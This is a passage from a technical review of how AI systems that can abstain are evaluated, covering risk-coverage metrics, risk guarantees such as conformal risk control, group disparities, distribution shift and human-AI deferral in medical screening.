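Traub and colleagues propose averaging generalized risk instead, which gives the area under the generalized risk coverage curve (AUGRC). Both systems have an AUGRC of 0.11. An error at rank t now contributes (N − t + 1)/N², so its weight falls by the same amount with each rank. AUGRC can be read directly as the share of all cases that become undetected errors, averaged over every coverage. A system can lower its generalized risk at a single threshold by abstaining more, but it can't lower its AUGRC this way because AUGRC averages over the same coverages for every system.

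AUGRC depends on only two properties of a system. One is its accuracy when it answers everything (acc). The other is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. The formula is:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² / 2

To see why, draw two cases at random and set the threshold at the first one's confidence. AUGRC is the probability that the system answers the second case and gets it wrong. This can happen in two ways:

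- The first answer is right and the second is wrong, which has a probability of acc × (1 − acc). The system gives the wrong answer only if it ranks above the right one, which has a probability of 1 − AUROC.
- Both answers are wrong, which has a probability of (1 − acc)². The second ranks above the first half the time.

P and Q both have an accuracy of 0.8 and an AUROC of 0.5, so the formula gives 0.08 + 0.02, or 0.10. The table's 0.11 is higher because it averages ten steps, while the formula treats coverage as continuous. The gap is (1 − acc)/2N, where N is the number of test cases, so it is negligible on a test with thousands of cases. At 80% accuracy, AUGRC can range from 0.02 for a perfect ranking to 0.18 for a completely reversed one.

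AURC can even be better for a system with both lower accuracy and lower AUROC. Suppose system R gets three cases wrong, at ranks 4, 5 and 6. Its accuracy is 70% against P's 80%, and its AUROC is 0.43 against 0.50, but its AURC is better, at 0.26 against 0.30. Its AUGRC is worse, at 0.18 against 0.11. The formula for AUGRC guarantees this, because AUGRC always improves when accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays the same.

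#### The effect on published rankings

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image datasets, once by AURC and once by AUGRC. The top three methods differed between the two rankings on five of the six datasets. Both rankings were stable when repeated on 500 random resamples of each test set, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. The experiment shows that the choice between AURC and AUGRC matters in practice, but the reason to prefer AUGRC is still the argument about weights.

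One comparison on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs, resembles the example of P and R. The method DG-Res had higher accuracy and a better ranking than its rival, but a worse AURC. DG-Res made 446 errors, and a handful of the most confident ones raised its AURC significantly. Both methods made their most confident errors on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabelled.

Incorrect reference answers are a good practical reason to be wary of AURC. A strong model is likely to be confident when it is right, so if the reference answer is wrong, the model's correct answer may be counted as an error near the top of the confidence ranking. AURC then gives that labeling mistake more weight than almost any real error by the model.

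#### Whether confident errors deserve extra weight

Luo and colleagues consider AURC's weights sensible, because confident answers remain when an operator raises the threshold. Comparing P and Q partly supports this view. Q makes no errors up to 40% coverage, while P's selective risk never falls below 11%. Someone who needs very reliable answers should therefore choose Q, even though AUGRC shows no difference between the two.

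But someone who needs answers to most cases should choose P, whose selective risk is about half of Q's between 60% and 90% coverage, yet AURC ranks P far behind Q. Neither AURC nor AUGRC can replace the curve, which shows both facts. If a leaderboard must use a single figure, AUGRC is the safer choice because a few bad labels can't dominate it and its value is easy to explain.

### Small test sets

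An AURC from a small test only estimates the value the system would have on an unlimited supply of similar cases. Zhou and colleagues derive each error's weight in that true value. If an error is more confident than a share G of all answers, its weight is −ln(1 − G). An error at the median confidence has a weight of 0.69, one above 90% of answers has 2.3, and one above 99% has 4.6. The average weight is 1, but the weight grows without limit toward the top of the ranking, where a small test has very few answers.

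They show that the usual estimates are generally biased, meaning that their average over many small tests differs from the true value. The bias shrinks as the test grows, and the error falls roughly in proportion to √(ln n / n), where n is the number of cases. Going from 100 to 10,000 cases therefore cuts the error by a factor of about seven, compared with ten for plain accuracy.

Zhou and colleagues checked this with image classifiers and with models that predict star ratings from Amazon reviews. They split each test set into batches of 8 to 1,024 cases and compared the batch estimates with the AURC of the whole set. The usual estimate got closer to the whole-set value as the batches grew. The SELE score, a simpler lower bound from *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, tended to be too low and sometimes became less accurate with more cases. Zhou and colleagues conclude that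 SELE isn't a reliable substitute.

The low-coverage end of any curve is noisy because it contains few answers. Luo and colleagues had this problem with MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They wanted at least 75% of answers to be right, so they chose a threshold for each model on 1,272 questions and applied it to another 1,273.

| Training reward | Coverage of test questions | Accuracy of those answers | Right answers (calculated) |
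|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers and calibration | 1.4% | 72.2% | 13 of 18 |
| Ranking right answers above wrong ones | 3.0% | 78.9% | 30 of 38 |

In the reported results, only the model trained on ranking met the target. One more correct answer would have given the calibrated model 14 out of 18, or 78%, which would also have met it. The 95% confidence interval for the successful model's accuracy runs from roughly 64% to 89%, so that model may not reliably meet the target either. A published curve should therefore show the number of answers or an error band at its low-coverage end. Choosing a threshold that guarantees a limit on the error rate for new cases requires further statistical methods.

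### Comparing models at matched coverage

Plotting a risk-coverage curve requires an answer to every case, including those the system would withhold at a high threshold. When a model trained to abstain outputs "I don't know" instead of an answer, an evaluator can't recover the missing answer by lowering a threshold. The model's results therefore give only a single point, with one coverage and one risk.

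Two models' accuracies are hard to compare if their coverages differ. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second model's accuracy on the 5% of questions it was most confident about could be anywhere from about 90%, if its confidence scores were worthless, to 100%, if they were perfect.

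Zhang and colleagues therefore compare methods at the same coverage. They take a model that answers every question, apply a threshold so that it answers only as many as the model trained to abstain, and compare the error rates. This method requires a full risk-coverage curve for only one of the two models.

One of their results shows clearly how much this matters. They used two published methods, UCPO and TruthRL, to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to abstain, and tested it on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The last column gives the result for the original model, with its least confident answers withheld until its coverage matched the trained model's.

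| Training method | Coverage | Selective risk | Original model's selective risk at the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCPO | 15% | 27% | 20% |
| TruthRL | 51% | 41% | 46% |

UCPO has much lower selective risk than TruthRL, but its coverage is 15%. At that coverage, the original model with a simple threshold would have made fewer errors, so UCPO's training made the trade-off worse. The TruthRL model did better than the original would have at TruthRL's coverage. The same pattern holds on average across three models and three sets of questions.

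An evaluator can extend the single point into a partial curve by filtering the answers that the trained model does give. Zhang and colleagues tried this on a TruthRL version of Qwen3-8B, using a small classifier to score the model's confidence. Their curve ran from zero coverage up to the model's own coverage. On two of the three sets of questions, the filtered model sometimes did better at low coverage than a model trained only for accuracy, but did worse near the highest coverage both reached. On the third set, the curves largely overlapped.

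A filter can't raise coverage. Retraining with a different reward for abstaining gave little control over coverage, which moved by less than five points in eight of nine settings.

### Better answers or better abstentions

A model trained to abstain can have a lower error rate because it withholds the right cases or because the training also improved its answers. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with an exact formula. Let r₀ be the original model's error rate when it answers everything, and let c be the coverage. Then:

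selective risk = r₀/c − answering ability − ((1 − c)/c) × distinguishing ability

Answering ability is the number of wrong answers the method corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. Distinguishing ability is the share of abstentions that were on questions the original model got wrong. Setting a threshold doesn't change the answers, so its answering ability is zero.

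Their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, illustrate the formula. The table converts them to counts per 1,000 questions. Each method answers 727 questions and abstains on 273.

| | Original model with a threshold | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers before abstaining | 398 | 398 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 237 | 235 |
| Wrong answers corrected, minus right ones spoiled | 0 | 45 |
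| Wrong answers remaining | 161 | 118 |
| Selective risk | 22% | 16% |

TruthRL withheld slightly fewer wrong answers than the threshold did. Its whole advantage came from the 45 extra questions it got right.

This result depends on a good confidence score. Across nine combinations of model and question set, the threshold's distinguishing ability averaged 59% when the score was the average probability of the words in the answer, 75% when the model judged its own answer, and 85% when the score measured agreement in meaning among ten further responses. TruthRL averaged 84%. An evaluator using the weakest score would have concluded that abstention training taught the model a great deal about when to abstain.

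The formula has a weakness because it scores each abstention by the original model's answer. If training taught a model the answer to a question and the model still abstained, the formula would count the abstention as good. TruthRL's distinguishing ability could therefore look somewhat better than it is.

#### Training for accuracy first

Zhang and colleagues also tried to get the better answers without abstention training. They trained each model only to answer correctly, then withheld answers whose confidence fell below a threshold. Accuracy training lowered selective risk in 81 of 90 comparisons with the untrained model at the same coverage. The average reduction across all 90 was 3.6 points.

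When a small classifier supplied the confidence scores, this approach had a lower average risk than all three abstention-training methods. The gap was 9.4 points for UCPO, 8.1 for the older R-Tuning method, and 1.5 for TruthRL. The first two gaps are convincing, especially since the original models with a threshold already beat both methods on average.

The 1.5-point gap with TruthRL is much less certain. The new approach won 17 of 27 comparisons, but its lead came from one model, Qwen3-8B, on which its risk was 5.1 points lower. Across the other two models, its average risk was 0.3 points higher. The grading is also too imprecise to establish such a small gap, because the grading model disagreed with human graders on 27 of 300 answers. The two approaches are probably about equally accurate, but only the one with a threshold lets the operator choose the coverage.

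All three models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and all the questions were short and factual. Larger models and longer tasks could give different results.

### Coverages nobody would use

An area under a curve includes every coverage, even those that no user would consider. A customer helpline that must answer at least 60% of questions doesn't need to know how a system performs when it answers only the tenth it is most confident about. If AURC included only coverages from 60% to 100%, system P would score 0.15 and system Q 0.26, where lower is better. The full AURC ranks Q ahead of P, so a helpline that relied on it would pick the wrong system.

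Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for applications in which some coverages are clearly irrelevant. Over the same range, the partial AUGRC is 0.12 for P and 0.20 for Q, so it also separates two systems that tie on the full version. But someone has to choose the range, and an evaluator who chose it after seeing the results could decide which system scores better, as with a penalty for wrong answers.

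Luo and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to improve its AURC, as their method does, doesn't guarantee better coverage at any particular error rate, because the improvement may come at coverages the user doesn't need. Their model had the best AURC of those they compared but could answer only 3% of the medical questions at the target accuracy.

This objection applies to the areas but not to the curve, since the helpline can read the range it needs from the curve. But the curves often show no overall winner. The curves for P and Q cross at 50% coverage, so the people running a leaderboard must decide which coverages matter before they can rank the two. This is inconvenient, but a single rank would hide a real difference between P and Q.

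### Cases without a usable confidence score

The more serious practical objection is that a curve needs a confidence score for every case. Blank or broken output has none, so Zhang and colleagues drop those questions. An evaluator could instead count those questions in the total and end the curve early. If 4% of the output were unusable, the curve would stop at 96% coverage, and the reader would see how much was missing.

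Good scores can also require a lot of compute or be unavailable. Measuring agreement among ten further responses means running the model many more times. The small classifier takes little compute to run, but it needs a set of answers already marked right or wrong and access to the model's internal activations, which outside evaluators of a commercial model usually don't have.

Asking for a stated confidence works with any model, but the confidence levels may be nearly identical. On questions that all three of their trained models got right, or all three got wrong, Luo and colleagues found that the model trained only for right answers stated an average confidence of 1.00 when it was right and 0.98 when it was wrong. On the medical questions, its accuracy was 67% even at the highest possible threshold. Breaking such ties at random would make the risk-coverage curve look smooth, but an operator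 could not reach most of the coverages on it by setting a threshold.

A risk-coverage curve describes a model together with a particular confidence score, and changing the score can alter the curve as much as changing the model. If two developers use different scores, their curves don't show which model is better, but a buyer who would use each model with its published score can still compare the curves.

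For a model that abstains by default, an evaluator can plot most of the risk-coverage curve by telling it to answer every question and state its confidence. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, it answered 98.5% of the SimpleQA questions, so confidence scores from such a run would span almost the full range of coverage. The evaluator should also plot the model's ordinary result as a separate point, because telling it to guess could change its answers as well as how often it answers.

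## The view that a maximum error rate should be fixed first

A hospital that can accept errors in at most 5% of its system's answers needs only one point on a risk-coverage curve, the highest coverage at which selective risk stays within 5%. On this view, the deployer should set the limit before the test, and the evaluator should report how many cases the system can answer without exceeding it. A system that can't meet the limit at any useful coverage isn't fit for the job, even if it does well elsewhere on the curve.

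People can often agree on a maximum error rate more easily than on the relative weights of errors and abstentions. Geifman and El-Yaniv ask readers to imagine weighing a driving error against an autopilot handing control back to the driver. Few people could defend a ratio between the two, but a regulator might be able to name a failure rate it would accept.

A limit on the average error rate can also allow answers that a penalty for each wrong answer would rule out. Suppose a system gives 400 answers and 4 are wrong. Under a 5% limit, it could add 100 answers that each have a 20% chance of being wrong, because the expected total of 24 errors in 500 answers is 4.8%. The people who receive those 100 answers would face an error rate four times the limit. A penalty of 19 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a 95% confidence threshold, would rule out all 100.

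### Selection with guaranteed risk

The error rate on a set of test cases is only an estimate of the rate on new ones, and it is too optimistic if the evaluator chose the threshold on the same cases, because some thresholds look good by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, selection with guaranteed risk, allows for both problems. The operator supplies a trained model, a confidence score, a risk limit, an acceptable probability of failure (δ) and a set of labelled cases that the model hasn't trained on. The procedure then searches for a threshold:

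1. Sort the labelled cases by confidence.
2. Set the threshold at the middle case, then count the answers at or above it and the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound on selective risk from those two counts.
4. If the bound is below the limit, lower the threshold so that the system answers more cases. Otherwise, raise it.
5. Repeat, halving the range each time, and report the last threshold together with its bound.

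The bound comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each number of errors in m independent answers. If the system made k errors, the bound is the error rate b at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of exactly δ:

Σ C(m, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ, summing over j = 0, 1, …, k

An error rate above b would make so few errors even less likely. With no errors, the formula reduces to (1 − b)ᵐ = δ. To claim a risk under 1% with 95% confidence, a system therefore needs enough answers to make 0.99ᵐ at most 0.05, which means at least 299 if none are wrong and more with each error.

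| Wrong answers | Answers needed for a 1% limit | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% |
| 3 | 773 | 0.39% |

In a test of this size, a system's observed error rate has to be well below the limit to show that the system meets it. Showing this for a looser limit of 5% takes only 59 answers without an error, while a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995.

Only answered cases count towards these totals, so a large benchmark can still be too small. A system that answers 5% of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions gives 216 answers. Even if all were right, the bound on its selective risk would be 1.4%.

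The search needs a further correction because it tries several thresholds, and each bound has a chance of being too low. With 5,000 labelled cases, repeatedly halving the range takes 13 steps. If each bound had a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one was too low could be as high as 65%. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore divide δ by the number of steps. With 13 steps, this raises the number of error-free answers needed for a 1% limit from 299 to 554.

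They tested the procedure on image classifiers with δ set at 0.001. The table gives coverage on images they had kept out of the search. ImageNet appears twice because its "top-5" version counts a classifier as right if the correct label is among the classifier's five best guesses.

| Limit on selective risk | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | ImageNet, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 84.7% | 21.3% | 25.9% | 59.4% |
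| 5% | 96.0% | 44.5% | 48.8% | 88.5% |

The error rate on the held-out images stayed below the bound in all 38 combinations of limit, dataset and classifier that they report. The classifiers are out of date, but the arithmetic applies to any model. The bound can still be far above the limit if the confidence score ranks answers badly, so a report should give both.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proposed a different guarantee in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). Their method limits the expected loss on the next case. For a system that can abstain, it works as follows:

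1. Give each labelled case a loss of 1 if the system answers it wrongly and 0 if the system answers correctly or abstains.
2. Add up the losses of the n labelled cases at each threshold.
3. Add 1 to the total, as if one more case had gone as badly as possible, and divide by n + 1.
4. Use the most lenient threshold at which the result is within the limit.

In the ten invented cases used earlier, the extra 1 makes one error count as 2/11, or 18%, and two errors as 3/11, or 27%. With a limit of 20%, the method therefore allows one error, so the system can answer the six cases it is most confident about.

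The guarantee depends on the labelled cases and the new one being exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. If the threshold were set with all n + 1 losses known, so that their average was within the limit, the new case's expected loss would be within the limit too, because the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. In practice its loss is unknown, so the method uses the largest possible loss instead. The resulting threshold is at least as strict as the one set with all the losses known, and a stricter threshold can't increase the loss.

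That last step fails for selective risk, which can rise when the threshold rises, as it did among the ten cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when a loss can rise with the threshold, the true risk can exceed the limit by almost any amount. The steps above therefore control generalized risk (wrong answers as a share of all cases). At 50% coverage, a 5% limit on generalized risk allows 10% of the answers to be wrong. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the proof to losses that can rise with the threshold, if the method of choosing the threshold is stable enough.

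The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets (sets of labelled cases) that an operator might have drawn. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states explicitly that the expectation covers the randomness in the threshold as well as in the new case. Suppose half of all calibration sets lead to a threshold with a 2% risk and the other half to one with an 8% risk. The average risk is 5%, which meets a 5% limit, but an operator with a single calibration set has a 50% chance of running a system with an 8% risk. Selection with guaranteed risk would limit the probability of exceeding 5% to δ.

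A high-probability guarantee requires more data than a guarantee on average. One error in ten cases met a 20% limit on average, but the 95% upper bound on generalized risk from the same counts is 39%. A company that recalibrates every week might reasonably accept a guarantee on average, since good and bad weeks offset each other. A hospital that calibrates once and runs the system for years should want a high-probability guarantee.

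### Judges with an agreement guarantee

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, applied a high-probability guarantee to language models that judge which of two replies is better. The user sets a minimum rate of agreement with the human majority. With probability at least 1 − δ, the judge meets that rate on the comparisons where it does not abstain.

Their search is simpler than halving the range. It starts at a strict threshold, lowers it step by step and stops as soon as the binomial bound exceeds the limit. Because the order is fixed in advance, every step can use the full δ. The search can go wrong only by accepting the first threshold that is truly too lenient, and the chance of that is at most δ. The starting threshold must let through enough cases for the bound to fall within the limit. For a 10% limit with δ at 0.1, that takes at least 22 answers, even if none is wrong.

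To compute the confidence score, Jung and colleagues prompt the judge five times and average the probabilities it gives. Each prompt uses a different set of example verdicts, which stands in for one human annotator. Each comparison goes first to Mistral-7B, a small model, and moves on to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 only if the previous judge's confidence score is too low.

They set the thresholds on 500 labelled comparisons with δ at 0.1 and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. The table compares their method with simpler uses of GPT-4. "Target met" is the share of splits in which agreement on the test comparisons reached the target.

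| Method | Summaries (90% target): coverage | Target met | Chat replies (85% target): coverage | Target met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides every comparison | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, threshold equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold at which observed agreement meets the target | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Three judges with the binomial bound | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

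The third row shows what an evaluator would get by reading a threshold from a risk-coverage curve. That method met the target about half the time, as expected for a threshold placed exactly at the limit. Using the binomial bound raised the success rate to about 90% with almost no loss of coverage, although the comparison isn't exact because the last row also uses two extra judges.

The guarantee holds for any judge the user picks, but coverage depends on the choice. With thresholds set by observed agreement, Mistral-7B alone could decide 5.6% of the summaries, GPT-3.5 alone 9.4%, and GPT-4 alone 57.7%. All three models are old, and current judges would probably decide more.

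The judges also left the more contested comparisons undecided. Jung and colleagues collected several human verdicts on each of a sample of chat comparisons. On average, 90% of people sided with the majority on the comparisons the judges decided, and 82% on those they didn't. It is sensible for a judge to abstain on contested comparisons, but a developer who ranked chatbots only on the decided ones would be using an easy sample, and the agreement guarantee wouldn't show this.

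### Errors concentrated in one group

A limit on the average error rate does little to control how errors are distributed among users. Suppose a system gives 600 answers, 560 to a large group of users and 40 to a small one. If 14 of the large group's answers and 16 of the small group's are wrong, the overall selective risk is 5%, but the risk is 2.5% for the large group and 40% for the small one.

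Abstention can widen such gaps. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five datasets in which models are known to rely on misleading shortcuts. In one of them, a set of chest X-rays, a model can learn to detect fluid around the lung by looking for the tube that doctors insert to treat it. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who are most likely to be undiagnosed.

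The clearest figures come from MultiNLI, which tests whether a model can decide if one sentence follows from another, and where words such as "not" can be a misleading shortcut. Jones and colleagues grouped the sentence pairs by correct label and by whether they contained such words, then lowered average coverage from 100% to 50%. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. Abstention cut the error rate by less than a third in the worst group and by more than three quarters in the next worst.

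On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more. Jones and colleagues explain this by giving each answer a margin, which is its confidence if it is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. Raising the confidence threshold for answering removes the answers with margins nearest zero. If a group's margins form a symmetric bell shape centred above zero, the remaining answers are mostly right and accuracy rises. If the centre is below zero, because the model is wrong on most of the group, the remaining answers are mostly confident mistakes and accuracy falls. Before abstaining, the model was right on fewer than half of the worst group in CelebA.

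They also compared each system with an imaginary one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them across groups at random. The real systems did substantially worse on the worst group. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets, so an evaluator who looked only at the overall curve would have missed the problem.

They propose reducing the gap before adding abstention, by training the model to minimize its loss on whichever group it handles worst. When models trained this way abstained more often, the worst group's accuracy rose consistently on all five datasets. But the training requires a group label for every example, which developers often don't have.

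#### A separate limit for each group

A deployer can instead require every group to meet the limit. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate threshold for each group. A case that fails its own group's threshold can still be accepted under a broader group's threshold. The method uses a binomial bound like Geifman and El-Yaniv's, despite its name, and divides δ by the number of groups so that the limit holds for all of them at once.

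This division requires many more answers when there are many groups. For a 1% limit at 95% confidence, one group needs 299 error-free answers. Five groups need 459 each, or 2,295 in total. The 14 subject categories of the MMLU-Pro test would need 561 each, or 7,854 in total.

Salem and colleagues tried the method with a 10% limit and three small models on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. They calibrated on half the questions and tested on the other half, and repeated this 500 times with different splits. The groups were easy, medium and hard questions.

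| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Trials over the limit | Coverage, group thresholds | Trials over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 11.0% | 47.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 9.0% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 9.4% | 8.4% | 3.0% |

With the single threshold, the error rate should have exceeded the limit in at most 5% of trials. Salem and colleagues blame the small calibration set, but a valid binomial bound accounts for sample size. A likelier cause is that they chose the most lenient of 100 candidate thresholds without correcting for the search. Chance variation in the test questions would also push some trials over the limit.

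The group thresholds kept Qwen3-4B's error rate at 1.8% on average, far below the 10% allowed. Much of the 37-point loss of coverage therefore came from thresholds that were stricter than the deployer required. On MMLU-Pro, which is harder, the method made the models abstain on almost every question at the same limit.

### New cases unlike the calibration cases

Even if the calculation is perfect, the guarantee covers only new cases that resemble the calibration cases. A change in the mix of easy and hard questions can break it. Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a mix that was half hard and only 17% easy. With one threshold, Qwen3-4B exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials. Its average error rate was 9.9%, so many of these failures were probably small, but that average left almost no margin below the limit.

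They defined "hard" questions as the ones on which the model itself was least confident, which might have exaggerated the problem. When they used another model's confidence to define difficulty, the figure for Qwen3-4B fell to 31%, still far too high. Setting a separate threshold for each difficulty level lowered it to 2%. This works because overall selective risk is a weighted average of the groups' risks, so if every group is within the limit, any mix of the same groups is too.

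Group thresholds can't help with kinds of questions missing from the calibration set. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained a model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other sources, such as news articles and trivia. When the model assigned its answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on the unfamiliar questions. An operator who had calibrated on SQuAD would accept many of the answers to those unfamiliar questions.

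Kamath and colleagues then trained a small separate classifier to predict whether the model was right. Its inputs were the passage length, the answer length and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on SQuAD questions and on questions from a source not used in the test.

| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
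| Classifier trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Classifier trained on SQuAD and another source | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Exposure to some unfamiliar questions therefore helps with others, though a large gap remains. These coverages are the highest possible on the test questions themselves, so they measure the quality of the scores, not whether a threshold set beforehand would have kept the error rate within the maximum. Some of the apparent overconfidence also came from the grading. Kamath and colleagues read 100 of the classifier's most confident errors for one pair of sources and found that 62 were acceptable answers that didn't match the reference wording.

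Newer results are mixed. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, asked Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 questions about videos, first with up to 18 frames from each video and then with 6. At the same confidence threshold, selective risk was 9.4% with up to 18 frames and 9.3% with 6, while coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. A deployer with a 10% limit would have stayed within it on these questions, although the 161 answers given with 6 frames are too few to rule out a true error rate of up to about 14%.

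Ortiz is more pessimistic, because average stated confidence fell only from 0.83 to 0.80 when two thirds of the frames were missing. But confidence should follow accuracy, not the number of frames. The error rate without a threshold rose by only 3.8 points, so it was roughly right for confidence to fall by about 3.

Jung and colleagues also checked whether their guarantee held under a realistic change by calibrating the judges on replies from one set of chatbots and testing them on replies from others. The judges still met the target in more than 90% of splits, with slightly lower coverage.

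Changing the prompt did far more damage in Salem and colleagues' tests. They set a threshold for Qwen3-4B with an ordinary prompt, then switched to one that asked the model to reason step by step. The error rate rose to 20.3%, twice the limit. More formal wording had almost no effect. An operator may make such changes routinely without thinking of the result as a new system, and the size of an edit doesn't show whether it will affect the error rate.

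Some researchers have tried to weaken the exchangeability assumption. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) adapts the average guarantee to cases that aren't exchangeable, but an operator still needs some information about how the new cases differ. Work on the standard method still assumes exchangeability. One example is *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026), which shows how to improve any valid rule for choosing the threshold.

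The more dependable reply is to recalibrate on labelled cases from the new setting. After the change of prompt, a new threshold brought Qwen3-4B's error rate down to 6.7%, though coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Salem and colleagues also measured how many labelled ARC Challenge questions were needed to set a threshold for Llama-3.1-8B on that test, using no other data. With 25 labelled questions the model could answer nothing, because showing that the error rate is within a 10% limit at 95% confidence requires at least 29 answers, even if all are correct. Coverage was 28% with 50 questions, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500.

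## Judging the whole system, including the cases it passes on

A limit on the error rate covers only the answers a system gives. If a model can answer 70% of questions within the limit, someone still has to deal with the other 30%, and any mistakes made there don't count toward the limit. Supporters of whole-system evaluation argue that the value of an abstention depends on what happens next. Referring a patient to a specialist who makes the right diagnosis that afternoon is almost as good as a right answer, but if she is referred to a hospital she can't get to, the result may be no better than missing the disease.

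They would judge a deployment by its system accuracy:

System accuracy = coverage × accuracy when answering + escalated share × accuracy of whoever receives those cases

Suppose an AI answers 80% of cases with a 5% error rate and passes the rest to human reviewers. The reviewers are right on 95% of cases when they handle everything. It is tempting to assume that they will also be right on 95% of the escalated cases, which would make the combination 95% accurate. But the escalated cases are harder than average, and the reviewers are right on only 75% of them:

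0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.76 + 0.15 = 0.91

Together, the AI and the reviewers are right on 91% of cases, which is worse than the 95% the reviewers achieve alone. Because the reviewers average 95% overall but only 75% on the hardest fifth, they must be right on all the easier cases. The AI's 5% error rate on those easier cases therefore adds four errors per hundred cases overall that the reviewers would not have made.

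The gain or loss from the combination depends on what the deployer compares it with:

- **Reviewers alone:** The reviewers decide the escalated cases either way, so only the answered cases matter. The gain is coverage × (AI accuracy − reviewer accuracy) on those cases, here 0.80 × (0.95 − 1.00), or a loss of 4 points.
- **AI alone:** Only the escalated cases matter. The gain is the escalated share × (reviewer accuracy − AI accuracy) on those cases. If the AI would have been right on 55% of them, this is 0.20 × (0.75 − 0.55), or 4 points.

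A deployer might still choose the combination. Per 1,000 cases, it makes 40 more errors than the reviewers alone but saves 800 reviews, or 20 for each extra error. That could be acceptable for sorting photographs but not for reading scans. Using reviewers alone is also only an option if there are enough of them to handle every case.

### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold escalates the cases on which the AI is least sure, even if the reviewer would do no better. Learning-to-defer methods also take the reviewer's strengths into account. If the AI has probability p of being right on a case and the reviewer has probability q, system accuracy is highest when the AI escalates every case in which q is greater than p. For example, the AI should keep a case if p is 60% and q is 50%, but escalate it if p is 90% and q is close to 100%.

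The reviewer's chance of being right, q, thus replaces the fixed credit that an evaluator would otherwise set for abstaining. If reviews are expensive, the deployer can require q to exceed the model's chance of being right, p, by some margin before passing a case on.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, cite work by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) and by Mozannar and Sontag (2020) as examples of the approach. Mozannar and Sontag developed a way to train one model both to predict and to defer. Methods like these need training examples that include both a human decision and the right answer, and many organizations don't have such examples.

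The approach works best when people and the AI are good at different things. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver scans, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing early scarring. Combining them reduced the number of cases that needed a radiologist by 74% to 92%.

Choosing better which cases to defer can also save work without improving accuracy. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added a measure of the model's uncertainty to an existing method. When diagnosing fluid around the lung, both versions had an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.96, but the new one deferred 36% of patients and the old one 69%, a difference that the F1 score alone would not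 show.

### Decision referral in German breast screening

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a system that makes only the decisions it is confident about. They used about 1.2 million mammograms from eight German screening sites. The system gives each exam a score and applies two thresholds:

1. If the score is below the lower threshold, the system marks the exam as normal.
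2. If the score is between the thresholds, the radiologist decides without seeing the AI's opinion.
3. If the score is above the upper threshold, the radiologist also reads the exam first. A "safety net" warning appears if the radiologist finds nothing suspicious.

The table gives sensitivity (cancers detected) and specificity (normal exams cleared) for two sites that the researchers hadn't used in development, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams.

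| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams correctly marked normal by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, more automation | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
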